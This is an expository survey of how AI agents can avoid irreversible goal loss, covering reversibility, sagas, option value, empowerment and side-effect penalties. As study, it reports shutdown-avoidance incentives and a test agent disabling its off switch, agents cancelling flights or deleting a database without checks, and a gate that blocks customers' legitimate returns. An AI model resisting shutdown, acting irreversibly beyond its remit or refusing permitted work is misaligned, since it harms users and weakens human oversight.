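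Their agent acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, where its losses are limited. It divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once it has enough evidence that acting there is harmful. The distance grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so 1,000 times as many rounds extend it by only about 7 units. Regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from the familiar situation, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret, because acting might be the best choice or a disaster, and the agent can't find out which without acting.

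Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no true traps, since enough further rounds can make up for any single loss. The model also requires that abstaining always be safe. The buyer at the closing shop can't abstain safely, because doing nothing today loses the goal.

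## Which actions can be undone, and at what cost?

An agent that can't tell which actions are traps may still fail if it refuses every action it can't undo, because a goal can require an irreversible action, such as the buyer's purchase in the parts example. A reversible action can also cause goal loss. For example, if the seller refunds part C in full but takes three days, the buyer gets its money back only after the deadline.

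*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that refuses an agent's tool call unless it can find a sequence of steps that would undo the call. The gate relies on a hand-written list of how to undo each tool's effects, with a score from 0 to 1 for each. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect outside the system scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses any call whose undo sequence scores below 0.8.

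In tests with six models in three areas of customer service, the gate raised the average reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations. With GPT-OSS-120B on retail tasks, it lowered the reward from 0.455 to 0.213. There, it most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers can legitimately ask for.

The gate helped four of the six models on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18. But when Kang and colleagues removed almost all the undo rules for one of these models, so that the gate refused nearly every change, the model improved about as much. The improvement may come from making fewer changes rather than from the gate correctly judging which ones the agent can undo.

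### Restoring an earlier state

Whether an action is reversible depends on what counts as the earlier state. If the state includes the time, no action is reversible. Planning researchers therefore choose a list of facts, such as where each object is, and ask whether later actions can restore them.

An action is *reversible* if, for every state in which the agent can take it, some later sequence of actions restores that state. It is *uniformly reversible* if a single sequence works for all those states. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call such a sequence a *reverse plan*.

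The difference between the two definitions matters to an agent that keeps no records. If an agent overwrites a file, some sequence of keystrokes would restore the old text, so the action is reversible. But without a copy of the text, the agent doesn't know which sequence that is. No single sequence works for every possible text, so the action is not uniformly reversible. The same problem arises whenever an action changes a fact that its preconditions don't specify, because several earlier states then lead to the same later one. The agent can avoid this problem by making a backup before it acts.

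An action may also be reversible only in some states. Faber and colleagues distinguish reversibility in every conceivable state, in the states that can arise in a particular task, and in the states that satisfy a chosen condition. The first is the hardest to meet, but engineers who establish it can rely on it in every task. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend the definitions from single actions to templates such as "move any object from any place to any other", and find that some of the resulting questions are undecidable.

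### When an action can turn out in several ways

If actions have uncertain outcomes, the way back may be uncertain too. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, build on definitions that Jakub Med and others published in 2024:

- An action is *weakly reversible* if, after each of its possible outcomes, some course of events leads back to the earlier state.
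- It is *strongly reversible* if the agent has a policy that always leads back in the end. This assumes that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible outcomes again and again.
- It is *strong-cyclic* if it is strongly reversible, but every such policy contains a loop. The agent is then sure to get back, but there is no limit on how many attempts it may need.

Canonaco and colleagues add costs, defining two budgets for undoing an action. Each possible outcome of the action has a lowest-cost way back, and the weak budget is the highest of those costs. The strong budget is the most that a policy could have to spend on getting back, however events turn out. An action is *k-bounded* if the relevant budget is at most *k*.

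Their example is an agent that shops online for a user:

| Action | Cost | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | The agent finds a suitable item |
| Add to cart | 1 | The item is in the cart, or it has sold out and the agent must search again |
| Remove from cart | 1 | The agent is back at the item it found |
| Place order | 1 | The order is waiting to ship, or has already shipped |
| Cancel an unshipped order | 1 | The agent must search again |
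| Return a shipped item | 10 | The agent must search again |

The agent can undo adding an item to the cart in one step. If the item is in the cart, the agent removes it, and if it has sold out, the agent searches again. Either step is certain to work, so both budgets are 1.

To undo an order and have the item back in the cart, the agent must cancel the order, search for the item again and add it, at a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return it first, and the total is 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, and every failure requires another search and another attempt, so the action is strong-cyclic and the cost of undoing it has no upper limit.

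The average cost of undoing an action can be low even when the worst-case cost is unlimited. If adding the item worked half the time, undoing a shipped order would cost 14 on average. Canonaco and colleagues leave averages out because their models contain no probabilities.

The definition also requires more than most users would. A user who regrets an order usually wants the money back, not the item back in the cart. Cancelling or returning the order gets the money back at a cost of at most 10, with no loop, and only restoring the cart makes the cost unlimited.

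### How many actions have a guaranteed way back?

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from 20 planning benchmarks. To find the weak budget, their program treats the agent as if it could choose the outcome of each action, and looks for the cheapest plan back. For the strong budget, it has to find a policy that copes with every outcome. With every action costing 1, the results were:

| Result | Number of actions |
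|---|---|
| Way back with a worst-case limit | 383 |
| Way back certain in the end, but with no limit found | 506 |
| Way back possible, but no guarantee found | 10 |
| Ways back from different outcomes found, but not combined into one policy | 1 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Undecided | 813 |

All 383 actions in the first row could be undone at a cost of 2 or less. The second row is weak evidence about planning problems in general, because 504 of its 506 actions come from one benchmark.

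The program considers only ways back that involve the facts in the action's preconditions. A way back that uses other facts, or has no loop, may need a smaller budget, so the budgets are upper limits.

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable strong budget. On these benchmarks, the agent could take only about a fifth of actions without asking. Most of the others are not known to be dangerous. Many are strong-cyclic or undecided, so the agent would often interrupt people about harmless steps.

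### Making up for an action

Database designers had to deal with actions that nobody can exactly undo in the 1980s. A long transaction, such as processing an insurance claim, locks the records it uses and keeps other users waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, which they called a *saga*. Each short transaction releases its records when it finishes. Each one except the last also has a *compensating transaction*, *C*ᵢ, which makes up for its effects. The system guarantees that one of two things happens:

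- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, so that the whole task is complete, or
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁, so that the system has compensated for every completed step, starting with the latest.

A compensating transaction undoes the effect of its own step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 50 bookings, a saga adds one, and two other customers then book. If the saga fails, its compensating transaction subtracts one from 53 and leaves 52. Restoring the total to 50 would erase the other customers' bookings.

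Cancelling the booking doesn't undo every effect. If the saga briefly held the last seat, the airline may have turned away another customer in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that sagas can read each other's partial results in exchange for releasing records early.

The guarantee also requires that the compensating programs still exist when the system has to run them. A crash could destroy them, so one suggestion in the paper is to have *T*₁ store all the later programs in the database before the rest of the task begins. After a crash, the system may also be able to resume from a saved point and finish the missing steps.

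The last step in a task needs no compensation, because no later step can fail. If a task contains one step that can't be compensated for, such as sending a payment abroad, the designer should put it last where possible.

### When the instructions change midway

An agent may also need to undo a step that was correct when it took it, because the user has since changed the goal. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of language-model agents into four classes, according to what happens if an action conflicts with new instructions:

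| Class | Examples | What a conflict costs |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | reading a file, fetching a web page | nothing |
| Reversible | creating a file, which the agent can delete | the cost of the inverse action, usually small |
| Compensable | sending an email, booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | a cost that no planner can avoid |
| Irreversible | a settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data | the agent can't fully meet the new instructions |

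"Idempotent" usually describes an action that has no further effect when repeated, such as deleting a file. Zhai and colleagues use the term only for actions that don't change the world.

Classifications by reversibility assign each tool to a class in advance, but the right class can depend on what the user wants later. For example, after an agent sends an email, it can send a follow-up if the user wants to correct a meeting time, but a follow-up won't help if the user wants the recipients to forget a secret.

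When new instructions arrive, one agent looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. It returns to the point just before that action, reversing or compensating for everything it has done since, and makes a new plan. In one run, when a user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue, the agent kept eight earlier steps and had to compensate for only one.

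Zhai and colleagues compared this rule with other responses in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Earlier steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew them from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
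| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored them | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and discarded far fewer steps. It also needed fewer cleanup actions, 0.78 per run instead of 3.44. But it used more tokens than starting again.

In longer tasks, the rule can undo steps that the user still wants, because it undoes the conflicting step and every step after it. An agent that booked the wrong hotel and then the right flight would cancel both and might pay two cancellation fees. The experiment hardly tests this, since the agent discarded less than one step on average. A better rule would track which steps depend on the conflicting one.

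### Why more attempts may not help

When an agent can't undo a mistake or make up for it, the risk grows with every step. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) models this for AI systems that can change files, databases and other resources. Let *R*(*e*) be 1 if some finite sequence of actions leads from state *e* to the goal, and 0 otherwise. Goal loss happens at the step where *R* falls from 1 to 0.

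The agent may be unable to calculate *R*. In the closing shop example, if the agent buys A and will turn out to need B, the purchase causes goal loss immediately, but the agent can't know this until the morning.

Wang calls a task "fully reversible" if the probability of goal loss is zero at every step. Such a task may still include actions that nobody can undo, as long as they never put the goal out of reach. This property therefore differs from reversibility in planning.

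Let π*ₜ* be the probability of goal loss at step *t*, given that none has happened before. The probability that the goal is still reachable after *H* steps is

(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) ⋯ (1 − π*_H*).

If each step carries a constant 1% risk of putting the goal permanently out of reach, the chance that the agent can still achieve it is 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. To keep that chance at 90% over 100 steps, the agent would have to reduce the risk to about 0.1% per step.

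An agent that runs forever has some chance of always keeping its goal reachable only if no single step is certain to put the goal out of reach and the risks of all the steps have a finite sum. Risks that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, and with those risks the goal has only a 1 in 100 chance of still being reachable after 99 steps. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the goal has a 1 in 2 chance of staying reachable forever.

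Wang also considers an agent that can retry. Suppose a task has *L* stages. Each attempt at a stage completes it with probability *p*, loses the goal with probability π, and otherwise changes nothing, so the agent tries again. The agent succeeds with probability

(*p* / (*p* + π))^*L*.

For a task with ten stages, this gives:

| Chance of completing a stage per attempt | Chance of goal loss per attempt | Chance of success | Average number of attempts |
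|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 1% | 82% | 18 |
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | 39% | 61 |

A less capable agent needs more attempts to finish. If the goal can't be lost, this only delays success, but otherwise each extra attempt is another chance to lose it. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, because the agent in this model already keeps trying until it finishes or loses the goal.

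If every route to the goal passes through at least *m* points where the next action has a risk of at least *r* of putting the goal permanently out of reach, no strategy can succeed with a probability above (1 − *r*)^*m*, whatever resources it uses. To raise that limit, someone has to make those actions less risky or provide another route.

Repeated attempts help if each one starts from a saved copy of the original state. An agent that gets through 100 steps 37% of the time has about a 75% chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts. This is a good reason to let an agent practise on a copy of a database before it works on the real one.

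The formulas are simple once we know the risks, but the risks are hard to measure. Wang notes that an outside observer often can't tell whether a call made progress, did nothing or lost the goal, and leaves open how to estimate these probabilities.

### Committing only to steps with a way out

Agents that browse the web often search by acting. They try a link, look at the result, and go back if it isn't useful. This works until an action changes something on the server. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates safe actions, such as scrolling, from destructive ones, such as submitting a form, and its agent delays the destructive ones. After a destructive action, the agent treats every earlier page state as invalid and starts a new search from its current state.

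The agent predicts which actions are destructive, for example by treating most buttons as potentially destructive. After the action, it checks its prediction against the type of request the browser sent. This check keeps the agent from returning to pages that no longer match its records, but comes too late to prevent the action.

An agent with a model of its surroundings can look ahead instead, but it may not have time to plan all the way to the goal. In *real-time search*, the agent must choose each action within a fixed time, so it examines some nearby states and heads for the most promising one. Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) found in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* that a standard method of this kind often ran into dead ends, even when it could examine 1,000 states before acting. In one test, a car on a racetrack could change its speed by only one unit per step.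 The standard method heads for states close to the finish, and in those states the car is often going too fast to stop.

Their method, SafeRTS, needs a test that identifies *safe* states, from which the goal is probably still reachable. On the racetrack, a state is safe if the car is standing still. The agent then works as follows:

1. It searches towards the goal, examining a small number of states.
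2. It takes the most promising state it has found and looks for a path from there to a safe state.
3. If it finds one, it records that the states on that path have a way to safety. If not, it doubles the effort for the next round.
4. When its time runs out, it moves towards the most promising state with a known way to safety. If there is none, it stays where it is, if it can.

SafeRTS resembles the predictive controllers that end every plan in a state where the car can stop, but it searches for a path to safety as it runs, so it doesn't need a safe set calculated in advance.

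How far the agent can look ahead limits how fast it can go. In a simpler version that searches every path up to *k* steps long, the car never goes faster than *k* − 1, because at a higher speed it would need more steps to stop than it can check.

Cserna and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SafeRTS always keeps the agent safe and eventually reaches the goal. The main conditions are that there are finitely many states, the start and goal are safe, the goal is reachable from every safe state, and the agent can stay put in any safe state. The proof uses a slightly different rule for choosing moves than their main experiments do. SafeRTS never failed in those experiments, even in a second test, which had moving obstacles and a starting state that wasn't always safe.

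They also prove that no algorithm can keep an agent safe in every environment. Suppose a path forks, with one branch leading to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the two look the same as far as the agent can search in the time it has. Whichever branch an algorithm picks, there is an environment where that branch is the dead end. Like the agent at the two doors, this agent can't tell which choice is safe, although it has a complete model and lacks only the time to use it. If the agent can safely wait at the fork, SafeRTS keeps extending the same search until it finds out which branch leads to the goal.

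## When is it worth paying to keep options open?

Waiting until it is clear which step is safe usually means giving something up. If the shop in the parts example is open tomorrow, the best-effort rule requires the buyer to wait and pay 90 instead of 60 today, even if it is 99% sure that it needs part A. Whether the guarantee is worth the extra 30 depends on how much the buyer would lose by buying the wrong part. Economists have had a way to calculate this since the 1970s.

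### The value of later information

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is irreversible, and nobody knows yet how valuable the land will be if it stays wild. Cost-benefit analysts often replace such unknown benefits with their expected values, and Fisher admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that he has done so too. This makes development look better than it is, because it ignores the benefit of being able to wait and choose after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit *quasi-option value*.

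Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, derives it with a two-period model. Suppose an agent waits in the first period and chooses an action *x* in the second. The result is worth *u*(*x*, θ), where θ is a fact the agent doesn't know at the start. Let E be the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ.

- If the agent learns θ before choosing, waiting is worth E[max*ₓ* *u*(*x*, θ)].
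- If it has to choose without learning θ, waiting is worth max*ₓ* E[*u*(*x*, θ)].

The quasi-option value is the first amount minus the second. It is never negative, because an agent that learns θ can ignore it and make the choice it would have made without it.

Now suppose success is worth 200 to the buyer and requires A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Buying A today is worth 200*p* − 60 on average. Waiting is worth 200 − 90 = 110 for certain, so it is better than buying A as long as *p* is below 0.85.

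| | 70% sure it needs A | 90% sure it needs A |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A today | 80 | 120 |
| Buy A tomorrow, ignoring the news | 50 | 90 |
| Wait for the news, then buy the right part | 110 | 110 |
| Quasi-option value (third row minus second) | 60 | 20 |

At 70%, the news prevents a loss of 200 in the 30% of cases where the buyer would have chosen the wrong part, so it is worth 60, more than the 30 that waiting adds to the price. At 90%, the news is worth only 20, so the buyer should buy A today, even though the purchase is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

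If success is worth *W*, the buyer should wait when (1 − *p*)*W* is more than 30. A buyer that is 99% sure should wait only if success is worth more than 3,000. Always insisting on the guarantee makes sense only if no saving could make up for even a tiny chance of failure.

### Real options

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment treats the chance to invest as a *real option*. Like a financial option, it gives a firm the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a certain price. They define option value as the best result available to a firm that can postpone and learn, minus the best result if it must decide now whether to invest. For the buyer, option value is 110 − 80 = 30 at 70%, and 120 − 120 = 0 at 90%.

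Fisher argued in 1997 that the two option values are equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that they are not, and the buyer's figures confirm this. Traeger explains that quasi-option value measures how much an agent who waits gains from learning. Dixit and Pindyck's value assumes the agent will learn and measures the gain from waiting. Their value is easier to use, because the agent should wait whenever it is positive. Quasi-option value shows how much of the benefit of waiting comes from the new information.

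### What the calculation assumes

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that the calculation applies only if the agent faces uncertainty, can't undo its action and can learn by waiting. If the shop gave an immediate full refund for part A, the buyer would do better to buy it today and exchange it if necessary.

The information must also arrive whether or not the agent acts. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, an oil company can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling exploratory wells. If only acting produces information, the case for at least some action is stronger. They think this is rare for environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is usually about the damage, and research can reduce that uncertainty without any development. Hanemann (1989) says in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions also change if the agent can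 act partially, rather than only fully or not at all.

There are few estimates of how much quasi-option value matters. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay.

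### One way to succeed, or as many options as possible?

An agent without these probabilities needs a simpler rule. It could stay where it can still guarantee its goal and otherwise act freely, as a regulation map allows. Or it could maximise the number or value of the states it can still reach. The second rule doesn't require knowing the goal, which is useful if somebody may change the goal or has described it wrongly.

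The first aim allows the robot that must stay out of the flooded cellar to move into the locked yard. The second aim counts against this move, because a robot in the yard has only one possible future and can't take on a new task elsewhere.

### Empowerment

The best-known measure of an agent's options is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define as the most information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later observations:

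max I(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and I is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If every sequence of actions has a certain outcome, empowerment is log₂ of the number of outcomes that the agent can tell apart. Looking one move ahead, the robot has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits in the hall, which leads to three rooms, and 0 bits in the yard.

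Empowerment depends on how many different outcomes an agent's actions can produce, not on how many actions it has. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. The agent's empowerment is one bit, because its actions lead to only two distinct outcomes.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses the example of a corkscrew to motivate the measure. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations. In early tests, maximising empowerment drew simulated agents towards objects they could move. Klyubin and colleagues also made it the only aim for a cart with a pole hinged to its top, a standard test in which the controller is normally instructed to keep the pole upright. They found that empowerment gave the cart preferred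 states and behaviour without that instruction.

Empowerment measures an agent's options only within a fixed time horizon, so an action that removes options ten steps from now doesn't lower the agent's three-step empowerment.

### Penalising lost options

Another approach gives the agent a task and subtracts a penalty for the options that it destroys along the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's present state *s* with a baseline state *b*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

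(1/|*S*|) Σ*ᵧ* max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where *S* is now the set of all states, *y* runs over these states, and *R*(*s*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *y*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. This is *relative reachability*, the average loss of access to other states.

A simpler penalty that measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and couldn't exactly restore the original state whichever way it pushed. With the simpler penalty, it took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it could never be moved again. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

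The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues tested three:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to cancel the change |
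| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these, but the agent must predict the delayed effects of each action |

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a list of extra goals. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most reward that the agent could earn for extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

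Σ*ᵢ* |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent divides this by Σ*ᵢ* *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from its reward for the task.

The extra goals can be random. In the box test, five were enough to stop the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Turner and colleagues explain that when an action makes one goal harder, it often makes many others harder too. For example, spilled paint hinders every task that needs a clean floor. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that in larger simulated worlds, a single random goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects.

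These experiments all used simulations, and relative reachability is impractical to compute exactly in anything much larger than a small grid. Overman and Bayati (2026) also point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation provides no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They keep the form of the penalty, but replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers and adjust λ after each observed result.

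### Waiting can use up an option

Waiting doesn't always keep an agent's options open. Suppose the buyer is 70% sure that it needs A, and the shop will open tomorrow with probability *q*. Waiting is worth 110*q* and buying A today is worth 80, so the buyer should wait only if the shop is at least 73% likely to open.

Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) describes the same conflict in pollution policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, but pollution also lasts, which favours acting now. In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion, and in ten years we will learn whether the pollution does more or less harm than we now expect. Waiting those ten years is better by $87 million if 2% of the pollutant disappears each year, but acting now is better by $162 million if only 1% does.

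Economists can include the losses from delay in their calculations. This is harder to do with penalties that treat inaction as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with the crash. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

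### Counting can miss the option that matters

An agent often can't keep every option. Making an omelette, for example, uses up the eggs. A measure that only counts options is of little help with such choices. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, the agent's empowerment might not change, even though the sushi would be gone.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly counting can fail. In their example, a robot assists a person who has one of four possible goals. The robot can choose between two arrangements:

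- The person can flip any of seven switches, none of which helps with any goal, and all four goals are blocked. The person has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, so three steps give 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment.
- The switches are frozen, but the person can reach any of the four goals. There are only 13 possible courses of events, or about 3.7 bits.

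A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would never achieve anything.

One response is to decide in advance which options count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) measures an agent's influence only over selected parts of the state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss a measure that adds up the person's chance of attaining each possible goal if they pursued it, which ranks the second arrangement higher. All these corrections require some knowledge of what matters, so they lose part of the appeal of counting options. If the list of goals leaves out the one the person turns out to have, the corrected measure can miss it too.

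### An agent that never commits

A buyer that maximised the number of things it could still buy would never buy anything, and neither would one that must always be able to get its money back. A penalty can cause the same problem. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer get any reward for the extra goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ. The reward for the task was 1, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

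Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. This is practical as long as the agent's inaction does no harm while the designer adjusts λ. The problem doesn't arise with quasi-option value, because an option is worth only what the agent will gain by using it. The buyer waits for the news to buy the right part, and waiting has no further value once the news has arrived.

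### Whose options?

An agent can also keep its own options open by taking them from others. If the shop has only one of each part, a buyer who can afford both can guarantee success by buying them, but that leaves neither for the next customer.

An agent may have reason to keep options open even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or carry on and choose among three other outcomes. If we assign the four outcomes independent random values from the same range, the best one is among the three with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability is 99%. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's thesis, proves more generally that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies for most goals keep more options open, and for most goals that includes not being switched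 off. These theorems are about the range of possible goals and don't establish which ones a trained system will have.

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an off switch that the agent could disable. Their baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. But penalising any change also discourages useful improvements, and it can fail when an effect takes time to appear. In Turner and colleagues' basic version, the agent disabled the switch because the penalty measured effects only one step ahead and the shutdown was two steps away.

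Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that taking options from others is often short-sighted. Agents that depend on each other can do more together than alone, so protecting others' options can give an agent more options of its own in the long run. This is plausible for agents that need each other, but it gives others little protection from an agent that can manage alone.

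Aiming only to keep one guaranteed route to the goal avoids part of the problem. A buyer that is already sure of getting the right part has no reason to buy up the rest of the stock. But if being switched off would prevent an agent from reaching its goal, even this aim gives it a reason to resist, unless the designer writes the goal so that a shutdown doesn't count as failure.

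## How can an agent's plan be checked before its first step?

AI agents often take an irreversible step before they find out whether they can finish the task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task and stop or ask in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing tool or a contradiction in the instructions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop or ask.

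In one task, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. More information would often not have helped, because in 74% of the failures where the reason to stop came up during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output. The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that asked only for a report.

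*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The search tool showed one matching reservation but gave the number of matches as two. Across 36 models, the agents went ahead in 54% of runs, against 20% when the search listed both records. When Qwen3.5-27B went ahead after seeing only the count, it mentioned the other match in 63% of runs, but only after the action had gone through. The three newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always opened the second record and never went ahead. But when the search returned one record with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

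Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that an AI agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while many people online blamed Crane. Whoever was at fault, nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion, so any check has to happen before it starts.

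Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that benchmarks encourage agents to keep acting. For example, one benchmark scores database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores as well as one that looked it up. They propose blocking a tool call when the agent lacks an input, a confirmation of the current state or an authorisation. In 144 scenarios, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and kept the agent usable in 75% to 92% of the authorised ones. But a step that passes this check can still make a later step impossible, and detecting that requires checking the whole plan.

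### Four tests for a plan

A plan that allows for different outcomes is a strategy that the agent writes down before it starts. We can ask four things of it, each including the ones before:

1. *The plan works if all goes as expected.* At least one course of events that follows the plan reaches the goal. Planning researchers call this a *weak plan*.
2. *No branch gets stuck.* After every possible outcome, the plan either has a next step or comes to a deliberate end.
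3. *The goal stays possible after every outcome.* Wherever the plan has led, carrying on with it can still reach the goal. This is a *strong-cyclic plan*.
4. *The plan guarantees the goal using only what is known at each step.* This is a *strong plan*, provided that each step depends only on what the agent has observed.

Suppose the buyer from the parts example, which can't afford both parts, has no deadline and the shop stays open at tomorrow's prices.

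| Plan | What could go wrong | Highest test it passes | Kind of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A today | The buyer needs B, and the plan has no next step | 1 | weak |
| Buy A today; if it needs B, report failure and stop | The buyer needs B | 2 | weak |
| Wait for the news, then order the right part online, trying again whenever the website rejects the order | The website rejects every order | 3 | strong-cyclic |
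| Wait for the news, then buy the right part at the counter | Nothing | 4 | strong |

The second plan loses the goal as often as the first, though it ends more tidily. The third test is the AG EF property, which requires that the goal remain achievable from every state the plan can reach. A strong-cyclic plan assumes that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. With the original deadline of tomorrow evening, the website could reject orders until time ran out, so the third plan would no longer pass the third test.

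The knowledge condition in the fourth test rules out plans like "today, buy whichever part will turn out to be necessary". This plan succeeds in every future and costs only 60, but the buyer can't carry it out because it doesn't yet know which part it will need. A checker that treated the buyer's need as an ordinary variable would approve the plan.

### When an agent doesn't know the time

The same problem arises in scheduling when the agent doesn't control how long something takes. Suppose a cook must start a dish 5 to 10 minutes before a guest arrives, and the guest may arrive at any time from 12:00 to 12:30. For every arrival time, there is a suitable time to start cooking. If the guest comes at 12:20, for example, the cook should start between 12:10 and 12:15.

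But no strategy works, because the cook learns the arrival time only when the guest is at the door. To be ready for a guest at 12:00, the cook has to start by 11:55. The cook can't know by then when the guest will come, so the cook has to start by 11:55 in every case. If the guest then comes at 12:30, the cook will have started the dish at least 35 minutes earlier.

A schedule is *dynamically controllable* if the agent can time its actions using only what has already happened and still meet every time limit, however long the uncontrolled events take. The cook's schedule is not dynamically controllable, but a checker that looked for a suitable starting time for each arrival separately would always find one and wrongly approve the schedule.

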